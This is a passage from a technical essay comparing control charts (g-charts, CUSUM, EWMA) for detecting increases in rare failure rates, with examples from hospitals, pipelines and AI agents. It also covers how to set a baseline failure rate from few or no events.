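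The first test of the approach used simulated gaps with one risk factor and limits set to give a false alarm every 200 failures on average. When each step up in the risk factor multiplied the failure rate by about 1.6, a chart that did not adjust for it gave a false alarm every 188 failures. When each step multiplied the rate by about 7.4, it gave one every 29 failures. The adjusted chart stayed close to 200 in both cases. Risk adjustment is therefore worth the trouble when differences in risk are large, but hardly matters when they are modest.

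They then applied the method to 2,789 accidents on American oil pipelines from 2010 to 2017. The accident rate rose slightly with time, and the risk factors made little difference. The gaps between the last 100 accidents showed no clear sign of a change, and the signals the paper reports came from the cost of the accidents. The case study therefore shows how to build such a chart, but not that adjustment helps detect a change in gaps.

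There are also problems with the risk factors. The model has a single coefficient for the 46 states, so it appears to treat them as points on a numerical scale. It leaves out the length of pipeline in use, which is the nearest equivalent to a workload. One factor is the cause of the accident, which nobody knows until the accident has happened, so it can't describe the danger during the preceding gap. An agent's operator would make a similar mistake by recording the difficulty of failed tasks only, because the clock needs the difficulty of all tasks, including the thousands that went well.

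Risk adjustment can also hide a change that an operator wants to detect. If the model includes an increase in pipeline failures with age, the chart does not signal that increase. In the example of the agent with more risky tasks, the adjusted chart correctly shows that the agent is no worse at either kind of work, but its users now suffer twice as many severe failures per task. An operator who wants to detect changes in the overall failure rate as well as in risk-adjusted performance has to keep the unadjusted chart too.

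## How quickly do these charts notice that errors have become more frequent?

Detection speed depends mostly on whether the chart judges each gap between errors separately or adds up the evidence from many gaps. If the error rate doubles, a chart that judges single gaps takes about 93 baseline gaps on average to signal the change, while the Bernoulli CUSUM, which adds up evidence, takes about ten. Both figures assume that the charts have the same false-alarm rate.

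### False alarms and delay

The false-alarm interval is the average number of opportunities before a chart signals a change that hasn't happened. The detection delay is the average number of opportunities between a real change and the signal. A good chart has a long false-alarm interval and a short detection delay, but moving the control limits either lengthens both or shortens both.

Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, give an example of p-charts monitoring a complication that affects 1% of patients. A chart with 30 patients per point detects a doubling of that rate after 270 patients on average, while one with 200 per point takes 1,000. But the first chart gives a false alarm every 840 patients, and the second every 14,400. A fair comparison of detection delays therefore requires charts with the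 same false-alarm interval.

The false-alarm interval is an average, and actual times vary widely. False alarms on a stable process arrive more or less at random, so about 63% of them come sooner than average. A chart with a false-alarm interval of 370 baseline gaps has roughly a one in four chance of a false alarm within the first 100.

Statisticians call both quantities "average run lengths" but measure them in different units. Some count points on the chart, some count failures and others count opportunities. After the failure rate doubles, 20 failures take only ten baseline gaps, so the same delay is twice as large when counted in failures as when counted in baseline gaps.

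### One gap at a time

An operator who wants a warning only when failures become more frequent can put the whole 0.27% false-alarm probability on the lower limit of a g-chart with probability limits. The shortest 0.27% of gaps are those below about 0.27% of the average gap, so if an agent normally fails once in 10,000 tasks, its chart signals when one failure follows another within 27 tasks. At that rate, chance alone produces a gap that short once in 370 failures on average, which is the chart's false-alarm interval.

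If the failure rate doubles, the chance that a gap falls below the limit also doubles, to 0.54%. The chart then signals after 185 failures on average. Because failures come twice as fast, this takes about as long as 93 average gaps at the baseline rate.

When the failure rate is r times the baseline, the detection delay, measured in baseline gaps, is about the false-alarm interval divided by r². The interval is divided by r once because each gap is r times as likely to cross the limit, and again because failures arrive r times as fast. With a false-alarm interval of about 370 baseline gaps, a tripled rate takes about 41 baseline gaps to detect, and a tenfold rate takes about 3.7. Making false alarms half as frequent doubles the delay.

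The chart is slow because it uses only the latest gap. By the time it signals a doubling of the error rate, 184 earlier gaps have been shorter than usual on average, and none of them has counted towards the signal. Parakulum and Li (2025), in *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data*, make the same criticism of a chart for pairs of events. They say it is ineffective at detecting small and moderate changes because it uses only the latest observation.

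### Adding up the evidence

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total of the evidence that the process has changed. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and Reynolds and Stoumbos proposed a version for Bernoulli trials in 1999. A Bernoulli trial is an event with two possible outcomes, such as a task that either ends in a severe failure or does not.

The user first chooses the change that the chart should detect, as an odds ratio R. The odds of failure are the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure. When failures are rare, the odds are almost the same as the failure rate, so R = 2 means a doubling. A baseline rate of p0 then becomes

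p1 = R × p0/(1 + p0(R − 1))

After every opportunity, the chart compares how probable the outcome was at the raised rate p1 and at the baseline rate p0. The logarithm of the ratio between those two probabilities is the evidence from that opportunity. Neuburger and colleagues give the two possible values:

after a failure: ln R − ln(1 + p0(R − 1))

after a safe opportunity: −ln(1 + p0(R − 1))

The running total, or trace, starts at zero. Each failure raises it a lot and each safe opportunity lowers it a little. It never falls below zero, so a long safe period cannot build up a negative total that hides a later deterioration. The chart signals when the trace reaches a limit, h.

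For an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks, with R = 2, a failure adds 0.692 and a safe task subtracts 0.001. Suppose the agent fails on its 400th, 1,900th and 2,000th tasks:

1. The trace stays at zero for 399 tasks and rises to 0.692 on the 400th.
2. It is back at zero after about 690 more safe tasks.
3. It rises to 0.692 again on the 1,900th task.
4. It sinks to 0.593 during the next 99 tasks and rises to 1.285 on the 2,000th.

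The two failures close together have pushed the trace higher than one could, but it is still far below a typical limit of 3.5 to 5.

The smaller step should be negative, but *SPC Charts for Rare Events* prints it as −ln(1 − p0(R − 1)), which is positive, so the trace would rise after every safe opportunity. With the chapter's baseline of 0.7% for asphyxia and its limit of 3.5, the chart would signal that asphyxia had become more common after about 500 healthy births in a row. The chapter explains that the trace falls after a safe birth, and its chart of 2,193 births stays near zero, so the error seems to be in the printed formula and not in the software.

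### Estimating the delay

Two approximations show how the limit determines the false-alarm interval and the delay. For a chart designed to detect a failure rate r times the baseline,

false-alarm interval ≈ (e^h − h − 1)/I0, where I0 = p0(r − 1 − ln r)

detection delay ≈ (h − 1 + e^(−h))/I1, where I1 = p0(r ln r − r + 1)

At the baseline rate, failures add an average of p0 × ln r to the evidence per opportunity and the small steps down take away p0(r − 1), so the evidence falls by I0. After the change, failures are r times as frequent and add an average of p0 × r ln r per opportunity, so the evidence rises by I1.

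The delay is therefore roughly the distance to the limit, h, divided by the speed at which the trace climbs, so it grows in proportion to h. A false alarm occurs when a chance run of frequent errors carries the trace up to the limit despite its usual downward drift. The probability of such a run shrinks exponentially as h rises, so the interval between false alarms grows exponentially.

To detect a doubling of the error rate with a false-alarm interval of 370 baseline gaps, the first formula gives h = 4.78. The second formula then gives a delay of 9.8 baseline gaps, or about 20 failures. The chart of single gaps takes 93 baseline gaps, or 185 failures. Halving the frequency of false alarms adds less than two baseline gaps to the 9.8-gap delay.

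The formulas treat the trace as moving smoothly, but it jumps by 0.69 at each failure and usually overshoots the limit. An exact calculation for very rare failures gives a limit of about 4.55 instead of 4.78, but the delay is still about 9.8 baseline gaps. The formulas are therefore good for predicting the delay for a given false-alarm interval and less good for choosing the limit. For a 1% baseline and a limit of 3.5, the first formula gives a false-alarm interval of about 9,300 cases, an exact calculation gives about 12,000, and Neuburger and colleagues report 14,290.

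Their paper also gives a limit of 3.5 for a 10% baseline, with a false-alarm interval of 9,300 cases. That is probably a misprint, because at a 10% baseline a limit of 3.5 would give a false alarm about every 1,400 cases. The limit has to rise with the number of baseline gaps between false alarms, and 9,300 cases equal 93 baseline gaps at a 1% baseline but 930 at 10%.

*SPC Charts for Rare Events* suggests that a user whose record has been stable might tighten the limit from 3.5 to 3 or even 2.5. If the asphyxia rate doubled, a limit of 2.5 would cut the detection delay from about 1,000 births to 670. It would also cut the interval between false alarms from about 17,000 births to 5,400. With false alarms that frequent, a record of 2,193 births has about a three in ten chance of containing a false alarm of deterioration.

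Dividing the chart's values and its limit by ln 2 makes the chart easier to read. For the agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks, each failure then adds 1, each task subtracts 1/693, and the limit of 4.55 becomes about 6.6. The chart signals when the number of failures over some stretch of work exceeds the number of tasks divided by 693 by about 6.6. Seven failures within 300 tasks, ten within 2,400 or twenty within 9,300 are each enough.

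### Small and large increases

A CUSUM that works from the time between failures, instead of from individual opportunities, is called an exponential CUSUM. It starts from a value C, often zero, and updates it at each failure:

new C = the larger of 0 and (old C + k − gap)

A CUSUM chart's running total rises when the gap between errors is shorter than a reference value k and falls when it is longer. If gaps are measured as multiples of the average baseline gap, the usual choice of k is ln r/(r − 1), where r is the factor of increase in the error rate that the chart is designed to detect. For a doubling, k is 0.693. In *CUSUM design for detection of event-rate increases for a Poisson process*, Bourke (2021) calculated the detection delays for nine sizes of increase and ten false-alarm intervals. He shows that the same tables work for charts that count opportunities, as long as the baseline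 rate is no more than about 0.5%.

For a doubling of the error rate, Bourke gives a detection time of 17.3 failures (8.7 baseline gaps) when the false-alarm interval is 300 baseline gaps, and 19.7 failures (9.9 baseline gaps) when it is 500. The approximate formulas give slightly higher figures of 9.3 and 10.6 baseline gaps, partly because they assume that the trace is at zero when the rate changes, while Bourke averages over the positions the trace may have on a running chart.

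The table compares his CUSUM delays with those of a chart of single gaps. Both charts have a false-alarm interval of 500 baseline gaps, and each CUSUM is designed for the increase in its row.

| Failure rate | Single-gap chart: failures until signal | Single-gap chart: baseline gaps | CUSUM: failures until signal | CUSUM: baseline gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times baseline | 333 | 222 | 37.6 | 25 |
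| 2 times | 250 | 125 | 19.7 | 9.9 |
| 3 times | 167 | 56 | 11.3 | 3.8 |
| 5 times | 100 | 20 | 7.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 50 | 5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

The CUSUM detects increases of every size faster, but it is still slow to detect small ones. At a false-alarm interval of 370 baseline gaps, the formulas give a delay of about 74 baseline gaps for a 20% increase, even on a chart designed for that increase, because failures at 1.2 times the baseline rate look so much like failures at the baseline rate.

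Users rarely know in advance how large an increase will be, but designing a CUSUM for the wrong size delays detection only slightly. At the same false-alarm interval of 370, a CUSUM designed for a doubling takes about 27 baseline gaps to detect a 50% increase, compared with 25 for one designed for that increase. For a fivefold increase, it takes about two baseline gaps instead of 1.4. Neuburger and colleagues also found that the CUSUM was still faster than the other charts when the increase differed from the one it was designed to detect.

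Detection time also depends on when the error rate rises. Much of the research assumes that it rises at the moment of a failure. If it can rise at any moment, it is more likely to do so during a long gap between failures than a short one, because long gaps take up more time. The first failure after the change then tends to come at the end of a long gap, which counts as evidence of safety. With a false-alarm interval of 300, Bourke finds that a doubling takes 17.3 failures to detect if it happens at an arbitrary moment and 15.4 if it coincides with a failure, a difference of about one baseline gap.

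Clustered failures are a more serious problem. Bourke tested a CUSUM designed for random failures on gaps from a Weibull distribution. The false-alarm interval fell from 300 gaps with random failures to 98 with mildly clustered ones (a shape of 0.8) and 35 with a shape of 0.6, because clusters can look like increases in the failure rate. The delay in detecting a doubling of the failure rate fell much less, from 17.3 failures to 15.8 and then 13.6. When the gaps were slightly more even than random (a shape of 1.2), the false-alarm interval rose to about 1,025 gaps and the delay to 18.3 failures. An operator whose failures tend to come in bursts therefore needs a higher limit, and will wait longer for a true signal.

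### Four charts on hospital data

Neuburger and colleagues wanted to help clinical teams choose a chart, and compared four: the p-chart, the g-chart, the Bernoulli CUSUM and the exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA. An EWMA is a running average in which older observations count for less and less:

new average = (1 − λ) × old average + λ × latest observation

Each observation is 1 if the patient suffers the event and 0 otherwise. With λ set to 0.01, the latest patient has a weight of 1% and the patient 100 places earlier has a weight of about 0.4%.

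They aimed for a false-alarm interval of roughly 10,000 patients because they thought public reporting of deaths calls for few false alarms. At a baseline of 1%, the interval was about 14,400 patients, or 144 times the average baseline gap between deaths. To reach it, they grouped patients in 200s for the p-chart and widened the g-chart's limit from three standard deviations to about four. They also added rules for runs of points to the p-chart and set the CUSUM to detect a doubling or halving of the death rate. The table shows the average number of patients until each chart signalled.

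| Change from a 1% baseline | p-chart | EWMA | CUSUM | g-chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 2% | 1,000 | 990 | 750 | Never |
| Rises to 3% | 600 | 350 | 320 | Never |
| Falls to 0.5% | Never | Never | 1,500 | 2,400 |

The CUSUM's 750 patients equal 7.5 baseline gaps, close to the 754 patients that the approximate formulas give for that false-alarm interval. When the error rate doubles, the CUSUM's lead over the p-chart is 25%, much less than its lead over the chart of single gaps, because each p-chart point also combines evidence from many patients. But a p-chart with 200 patients per point can be impractical. Neuburger and colleagues note that a typical English hospital performs 25 to 30 operations a year for cancer of the oesophagus or stomach, so each point would take about seven years.

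"Never" in the table means that the chart's lower limit was at or near zero. At a 1% baseline, a g-chart that signalled whenever two patients in a row suffered the event would give a false alarm about once every 10,000 patients and detect a doubling of the event rate after about 2,500. It would take more than three times as long as the CUSUM to detect the doubling, despite giving more false alarms.

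The g-chart did detect a halving of the error rate, as its supporters claim, but the CUSUM was faster here too. With ordinary three-sigma limits instead of the wider limit, the g-chart's false-alarm interval was 5,400 patients and it detected the halving after 1,460. A CUSUM with the same false-alarm interval was still faster, taking 1,000.

At a baseline of 10%, the gap between the charts was smaller for a modest increase. A rise to 15% took 330 patients to detect on the CUSUM and 400 on both the p-chart and the EWMA. A rise to 20% took 70 patients on the CUSUM, 200 on the p-chart and 170 on the EWMA.

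They also plotted deaths within 90 days of bowel cancer surgery at one hospital, where the baseline was 3% and about 30 patients a month had the operation. The CUSUM signalled an increase in month 9, the EWMA in month 12, and the p-chart in month 13, when eight points in a row lay above the average. The g-chart gave no signal. This order matches the calculated delays, but one hospital's record can't show which chart is best, especially as nobody knows when, or whether, the true death rate changed.

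The study assumes that the baseline rate is known exactly and that every patient has the same risk, which favours all the charts it compares. Neuburger and colleagues recommend the CUSUM for patient safety, where early detection matters most, but call it the hardest of the four to construct and interpret. The height of its trace has no direct meaning, whereas a p-chart or an EWMA shows an estimate of the current rate.

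### Several gaps at a time

Some charts improve on a chart of single gaps without keeping a running total of evidence. The simplest plots the total of every two, three or more gaps and signals when that total is too short. Fang and colleagues calculated the delays for charts of one to four gaps, and for an EWMA of the gaps, all with a false-alarm interval of 500 gaps.

| Chart | Failures until signal, doubled rate | Failures until signal, fivefold rate |
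|---|---|---|
| Single gaps | 250.5 | 100.5 |
| Total of two gaps | 133 | 25.5 |
| Total of three gaps | 81 | 11.1 |
| Total of four gaps | 56 | 7.4 |
| EWMA of gaps | 18.6 | 6.9 |

A chart that totals four gaps per point detects a fivefold increase almost as quickly as the EWMA but takes three times as long to detect a doubling. A chart that totals ten gaps would detect a doubling sooner, after about 23 failures, but it could never signal before the tenth failure, however dangerous the agent had become. The best number of gaps therefore depends on the size of the increase, as Albers found.

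Charts that total several gaps can also be slower than comparisons suggest, because comparisons usually assume that the failure rate rises just as a new group of gaps begins. If it rises partway through a group, after a long safe period, that group's total is already too long to signal, and the chart cannot signal until the next group is complete. Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues point out in *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM Control* that this roughly doubles the time to detection in the worst case. They say they have never seen worst-case figures published for these charts.

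Fang and colleagues proposed more elaborate charts, which signal when short totals come close together. When the failure rate had already doubled at the start of monitoring, the best of these charts needed 10.4 failures to signal, compared with 18.6 for the EWMA. When the rate doubled after the charts had been running for some time, the new chart needed 18.6 and the EWMA 18.2. The early advantage came from a rule that lets the new chart signal on less evidence at the start than later. Saccucci and colleagues cite charts of this family as an example of how comparisons made only at the start of monitoring have misled quality engineers.

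An older scheme for monitoring birth defects, the Sets method, signals when several gaps in a row are all shorter than a limit. *A comparison of surveillance methods for small incidence rates* (Sego, Woodall and Reynolds, 2008) compared it and two modified versions with the Bernoulli CUSUM, measuring detection delays for charts that had been running for some time before the rate rose. The CUSUM was faster in all but a very few cases. *Applications of Control Charts in Medicine and Epidemiology*, a dissertation that covers the same comparison, says that many earlier studies of these methods reached misleading conclusions because they made unrealistic assumptions or overlooked hidden ones.

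The EWMA of gaps does much better, almost matching Bourke's CUSUM, which takes 17.7 failures to detect a doubling that coincides with a failure, at the same false-alarm interval. The EWMA was further behind in the hospital comparison, where it took 990 patients and the CUSUM took 750, probably because its average covered fewer events. With λ = 0.01, the hospital EWMA drew mainly on the last 100 or so patients, among whom only one event was likely at the baseline rate. Fang and colleagues applied λ = 0.1 to the gaps, so their average drew on about ten failures. For rare failures, an EWMA that updates at every opportunity needs a λ much smaller than 0.01 to cover as many.

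Polunchenko, Sokolov and Tartakovsky (2013), in *Optimal Design and Analysis of the Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Chart*, found that an EWMA with the best choice of λ and starting value performed almost as well as the best procedures known. They studied gaps that become longer, which indicates improvement, so their result is only indirect evidence that the EWMA detects deterioration well. They also point out that the CUSUM is not the best chart by every definition of delay. Moustakides's well-known 1986 proof in its favour concerns the worst case, in which the change comes when the trace is at its lowest.

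### Are the Bernoulli and geometric CUSUMs the same chart?

The geometric CUSUM is the exponential CUSUM with the gap between failures counted in opportunities. It changes only when a failure occurs, whereas the Bernoulli CUSUM changes at every opportunity. Chang and Gan proved in 2001 that the two charts can be set up to signal at the same failure in any record. Yet they concluded in the same paper, and again in 2007, that the geometric CUSUM was more sensitive to most increases.

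Saccucci and colleagues trace the contradiction to the starting values. A geometric CUSUM that starts at zero behaves as if a failure had just happened, because its first gap is measured from the start of monitoring. A Bernoulli CUSUM that starts at zero stays there until the first failure, and only then reaches the point where the geometric version began. This wait averages 1/p opportunities, where p is the current failure rate. In one case they recalculated, with a failure rate of 1%, the false-alarm interval was 29,248.55 opportunities for the Bernoulli chart and 29,148.55 for the geometric one, a difference of exactly 100, or 1/p.

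Chang and Gan started both charts at zero, which gave one a head start over the other. For an increase from 0.03% to 0.18%, they reported delays of 1,018 opportunities for the geometric chart and 1,514 for the Bernoulli chart. Saccucci and colleagues also found that some of the 2007 simulation results were wrong. When they gave equivalent charts matching starting values, the delays agreed exactly, both at the start of monitoring and later on.

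The head start matters most when the increase is large. After a sixfold increase like Chang and Gan's, the wait for the first failure accounts for much of the delay. After a doubling, that wait adds only half a baseline gap to a delay of about ten baseline gaps. Many users deliberately give the chart a head start, usually by starting the trace halfway to the limit, because the process may already be worse than it should be when monitoring begins or resumes after an attempted repair. In Saccucci and colleagues' calculations, the head start shortened the time between false alarms only slightly.

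The geometric and Bernoulli CUSUMs give the same signals, so the choice between them is practical. The geometric CUSUM suits a team that updates its chart by hand, because the chart needs no update until the next failure. The Bernoulli CUSUM suits automatic records of every opportunity, and it is the simpler choice for a user who also wants to detect improvement. A second trace, set for a halving of the rate, rises a little after every safe task and falls sharply at each failure, so it can signal an improvement during a long safe period, before the next failure occurs.

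## How can a baseline be set from a handful of events, or none?

The detection delays in the previous section assume that the operator knows the baseline rate. An estimate from ten past failures is typically off by about a third. With fewer failures or none, the operator can start with an informed guess and refine it as tasks accumulate, or chart against the highest tolerable rate.

### Two phases

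Statisticians divide charting into two phases. In Phase I, the operator uses past records to check that the process was stable and to estimate the baseline rate. In Phase II, the operator compares each new failure with limits based on that estimate. According to *Phase I Distribution-Free Control Charts for Individual Observations Using Runs and Patterns* (2025), the success of Phase II depends on Phase I.

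With a short record, it is almost impossible to check that the rate was stable. Five gaps can't contain a run of eight points, for example, and a doubling of the rate halfway through would look like chance. A few baseline gaps from a period with a higher rate may not matter much, though. Ross (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes*, simulated a chart that calculates, after every failure, the probability that the process is still at its baseline rate. When the failure rate rose fourfold after a baseline of 50 gaps, the chart took an average of 6.6 failures to signal the change. It took 7.2 when about 10% of the baseline gaps came from the deteriorated process.

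Ross keeps the baseline fixed once monitoring begins. If an operator kept updating it while an agent slowly got worse, the worse rate would gradually become the standard for judging the agent.

### How far off the estimate can be

The number of random failures in a fixed number of tasks has a standard deviation equal to the square root of its average. An estimated failure rate therefore has a relative error of about 1/√N after N failures, which is 32% for ten failures, 18% for 30 and 10% for 100. The g-chart of births had 15 gaps averaging 129 deliveries, so the standard error of that average is about 33 deliveries.

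For very small counts the error is lopsided, and an exact interval describes it better. Suppose an agent has three severe failures in 30,000 tasks. The upper end of the 95% interval is 8.77 expected failures, the number at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer. The lower end is 0.62, the number at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more. The best estimate is one failure in 10,000 tasks, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 48,000 to 1 in 3,400.

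### Three formulas for the rate

If N gaps between failures cover T tasks in total, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the failure rate is N/T, the rate that makes the recorded gaps most probable. This estimate is slightly too high on average because a record made up of complete gaps always ends at a failure.

Benneyan and Minitab both correct for this by using (N − 1)/T. Park and Wang showed that this version, which its users took to be unbiased, is slightly too low, and that the unbiased estimate is (N − 1)/(T − 1). They checked all three formulas on 10,000 simulated records for each setting. The table gives some of their results, along with the estimates for an agent that fails on its 400th, 1,900th and 2,000th tasks. (The 400 tasks before the first failure count as a gap, because the distribution is memoryless.)

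| Estimate | Formula | Agent with 3 failures in 2,000 tasks | Average error, true rate 0.1, ten gaps | Average error, true rate 0.5, ten gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | N/T | 0.0015 | +0.0098 | +0.0264 |
| Textbook | (N − 1)/T | 0.0010 | −0.0012 | −0.0263 |
| Corrected | (N − 1)/(T − 1) | 0.0010005 | 0.0000 | +0.0014 (simulation noise) |

For rare failures, T is so large that subtracting one from it barely changes the result, so the textbook formula is good enough. The maximum-likelihood estimate is too high by a factor of about N/(N − 1), which is 11% for ten gaps and 3% for 30. An operator who decides in advance to stop after a fixed number of tasks can divide failures by tasks without this bias.

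None of the formulas makes up for a short record. At a true rate of 0.1 with ten gaps, the typical error (the root of the mean squared error) is 0.033 for the corrected estimate, 0.032 for the textbook estimate and 0.037 for maximum likelihood. The correction removes a bias of 0.0012, but the typical error is nearly 30 times as large.

### What a wrong baseline does to false alarms

Negi simulated many users who build the same chart of gaps, with probability limits on both sides and an intended false-alarm interval of 370 gaps. Each user estimates the average gap from a separate baseline record of the same stable process. The last column of the table adds the number of tasks an agent would need at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

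| Failures in baseline | Average false-alarm interval | Standard deviation between users | Middle 90% of users | Tasks needed at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 339 | 136 | 102 to 513 | 300,000 |
| 100 | 360 | 90 | 201 to 495 | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 370 | 32 | 315 to 422 | 10 million |

With 30 baseline failures, the average user gets nearly the intended interval, but one in 20 gets a false alarm at least every 102 gaps and another one in 20 gets one only every 513 or more. Neither can tell from the chart which kind they have. The real spread is probably wider, because Negi assumes that users know the shape of the distribution and only have to estimate its scale. (One of his settings, with a shape of 10, gives an average of 570 for 30 failures. By his own formulas the shape should make no difference, so that result is probably an error.)

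Kim and Lee (2015), in *Adjustment of Control Limits for Geometric Charts*, calculated the same effect for a g-chart. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a baseline of 300,000 items gives an average interval of 356 and a standard deviation of 127, close to Negi's figures. They also show that with a baseline of 90,000 items, which should contain nine failures, the interval depends heavily on how many failures the baseline happens to contain. Nine failures give the intended 370, while seven give 516, 12 give 124 and 15 give 51. About one baseline in five contains 12 or more.

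Too many failures in the baseline make the average gap look short, so the upper limit is too low and the chart keeps signalling improvements that haven't happened. Kim and Lee propose widening the limits by an amount that depends on the baseline's size and number of failures. For the 90,000-item baseline, this raises the average interval from 322 to 369. But the standard deviation between users also rises, from 156 to 173, so the adjustment corrects the average but leaves the individual user no better off.

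The CUSUM, which detects a doubling much faster, is also more sensitive to a wrong baseline. Suppose an operator records 30 failures in 300,000 tasks and sets a CUSUM to detect a doubling, with an intended false-alarm interval of 3.7 million tasks (370 baseline gaps). An approximation like the one used for the detection delays gives these results:

- If the true rate is 18% higher than the estimate, a false alarm comes about every 1.1 million tasks.
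- If the true rate is 18% lower, a false alarm comes about every 20 million tasks, but a doubling takes about 190,000 tasks to detect, instead of 120,000 with the right baseline.

Both errors are of ordinary size for a baseline of 30 failures.

*A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) describes a stricter design criterion, which sets a minimum false-alarm interval and lets only a small share of possible baselines fall short of it. A simple way to meet it with a CUSUM that looks for deterioration is to use a cautious upper bound as the baseline rate. With 30 failures in 300,000 tasks, the 90% upper bound is 1.28 in 10,000, and only about one operator in ten would get more false alarms than intended. But if the original estimate of 1 in 10,000 was right, the chart takes about 180,000 tasks to detect a doubling of the rate instead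 of 98,000.

### No failures yet

If the baseline contains no failures, the estimated rate is zero and the limits cannot be calculated because their formulas divide by zero. Kim and Lee treat such a chart as one that signals at the next failure, whenever it occurs.

A clean record still sets an upper bound on the rate. The 95% bound is the largest rate at which n safe tasks in a row still have a 5% chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which for small p gives

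p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 tasks without a severe failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in 10,000, or about 1 in 3,300. A single failure in n tasks raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

*Effective Monitoring of Processes with Parts Per Million Defective* (Steiner and MacKay, 2004) cites a textbook recommendation that uses the same arithmetic in reverse. A sample must be larger than 3/p0, where p0 is the proportion defective, to have a 95% chance of including at least one defective item. At 50 defects per million, that is 60,000 items.

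To show that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, an agent therefore needs to complete 30,000 tasks without a severe failure. An agent whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of doing so, and an agent ten times safer still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in those 30,000 tasks. The rule also gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, so a chart based on it will miss a deterioration if the true rate is far below that limit.

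### Starting from an informed guess

An operator usually knows something about the failure rate before the first task, perhaps from testing or from a similar agent. In Bayesian statistics, the operator expresses this knowledge as a probability distribution for the failure rate, called a prior, and updates it as evidence arrives. The gamma distribution is the convenient choice for failure rates. It has two settings, a and b, and an average of a/b, so it works like an imaginary record of a failures in b tasks. Each real task adds 1 to b, and each real failure also adds 1 to a.

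Ross sets a and b from a best guess and its standard deviation: a is the square of the guess divided by the standard deviation, and b is a divided by the guess. Suppose the operator guesses a rate of 1 in 10,000, with a standard deviation half as large:

1. The prior has a = 2² = 4 and b = 4/0.0001 = 40,000.
2. After 20,000 safe tasks, a is still 4 and b is 60,000. The estimated rate has fallen to 1 in 15,000.
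3. The agent fails on its 25,000th task, so a = 5 and b = 65,000. The estimate rises to 1 in 13,000.

The 95% range for the rate now runs from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 6,300. Without the prior, one failure in 25,000 tasks would give a range from about 1 in 990,000 to 1 in 4,500.

Most of the extra precision comes from four failures that were assumed rather than observed. If the agent's true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, the estimate after 20,000 safe tasks is still nearly seven times too high, so the agent's failure rate could rise fivefold and remain below the baseline.

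Ross's simulations show how much a bad prior matters. The true failure rate rose from a baseline of 10 per unit of time to 40. He tuned each chart to give about one false alarm in 200 gaps.

| Prior guess (standard deviation) | Baseline gaps | Failures until signal | Rises missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (3) | 50 | 6.6 | None |
| 15 (5) | 50 | 7.2 | None |
| 15 (5) | 5 | 17.2 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 (10,000) | 50 | 6.8 | None |
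| 1,000 (10,000) | 5 | 17.0 | 19% |

Even an absurd prior does little harm with 50 real gaps, but with five, a guess that is 50% too high more than doubles the delay. The vague prior in the last row, which expresses almost no knowledge of the baseline, does worse still. The chart missed nearly a fifth of the fourfold increases, and its average delay covers only the ones it caught. Because the baseline was so uncertain, the chart needed an extremely strict threshold to limit false alarms. It signalled only when the probability that nothing had changed fell below 0.5%, compared with 48.5% in the first row.

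A prior helps most when failures are scarce, which is also when a mistake in it distorts the baseline most. An operator using one should at least recalculate the baseline with the prior guess set several times higher and several times lower, to see how much the result depends on it.

### Charting against a tolerated rate

An operator can avoid estimating a baseline by setting p0 to the highest failure rate it would accept, such as one deleted database in 10,000 tasks. The chart can then start at the first task, because it tests whether the agent's failure rate is above p0 rather than whether the agent has changed.

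Ross gives a Bayesian version, which signals when the probability that the rate lies in an acceptable region falls below a threshold. In his example, inspectors check batches of 500 items, a defect rate of up to 2% is acceptable, and the true rate drifts from 1% to 4%. With a threshold of 50%, the chart signals about three batches after the rate passes 2%, and it gives 0.26 early signals on average. With a threshold of 10%, it takes nine batches and almost never signals early. These delays are short because a batch contains about ten defects when the rate is 2%. An agent that fails on 1 in 10,000 tasks would need about 100,000 tasks to produce ten failures.

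If the baseline is a tolerated rate, an agent can get much worse without exceeding it. Suppose the tolerated rate is 1 in 10,000 and the agent's actual rate is half that. If the actual rate triples, it is 1.5 times the tolerated rate, and a CUSUM designed to detect a doubling of the tolerated rate takes about 270,000 tasks to signal. A CUSUM based on the agent's original rate and designed to detect a tripling would take fewer than 80,000. If the actual rate rises by only 80%, it stays below the tolerated rate, and the chart based on the tolerated rate is very unlikely to signal.

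Someone also has to choose the acceptable failure rate. Setting it too high to avoid awkward alarms makes the chart useless. If it is lower than the agent can achieve, the chart will signal repeatedly. Those signals would correctly show that the agent fails more often than its operator said was acceptable, so they wouldn't be false alarms in the usual sense.

### When the software keeps changing

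Factory operators can wait for a baseline because their process may run unchanged for years, but even there the wait can be too long. Steiner and MacKay cite advice to collect two dozen gaps between defects before charting. At five defects per million items, that takes about 4.8 million items, which they consider impractical for most processes.

An AI agent may change before it has produced even 30 failures. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, 30 failures take about 300,000 tasks, which is 60 days of work at 5,000 tasks a day and more than 11 years at 500 a week. A new model, new instructions or access to a new tool can change the failure rate, so the old record may no longer describe the agent. If the operator releases a new version of the busier agent every month and restarts the count each time, each version will produce about 15 failures, and the chart will never leave its baseline phase.

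Ross compared his chart with one that needs no known baseline rate and restarts after every change it detects. The restarting chart was slightly slower, taking 7.7 failures to detect a fourfold increase compared with 6.6 for his, and it missed about 1% of the increases. But the test had 50 gaps between failures from one change to the next, which is equivalent to 500,000 tasks for an agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks.

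Restarting the count is also wrong if the operator mainly wants to know whether the update made the agent more dangerous, because the new version's failure rate then becomes the baseline, however high it is. To detect harm from the update, the operator has to compare the new version with the old version's baseline. Restarting makes sense only for detecting later changes, such as a shift in how people use the agent.

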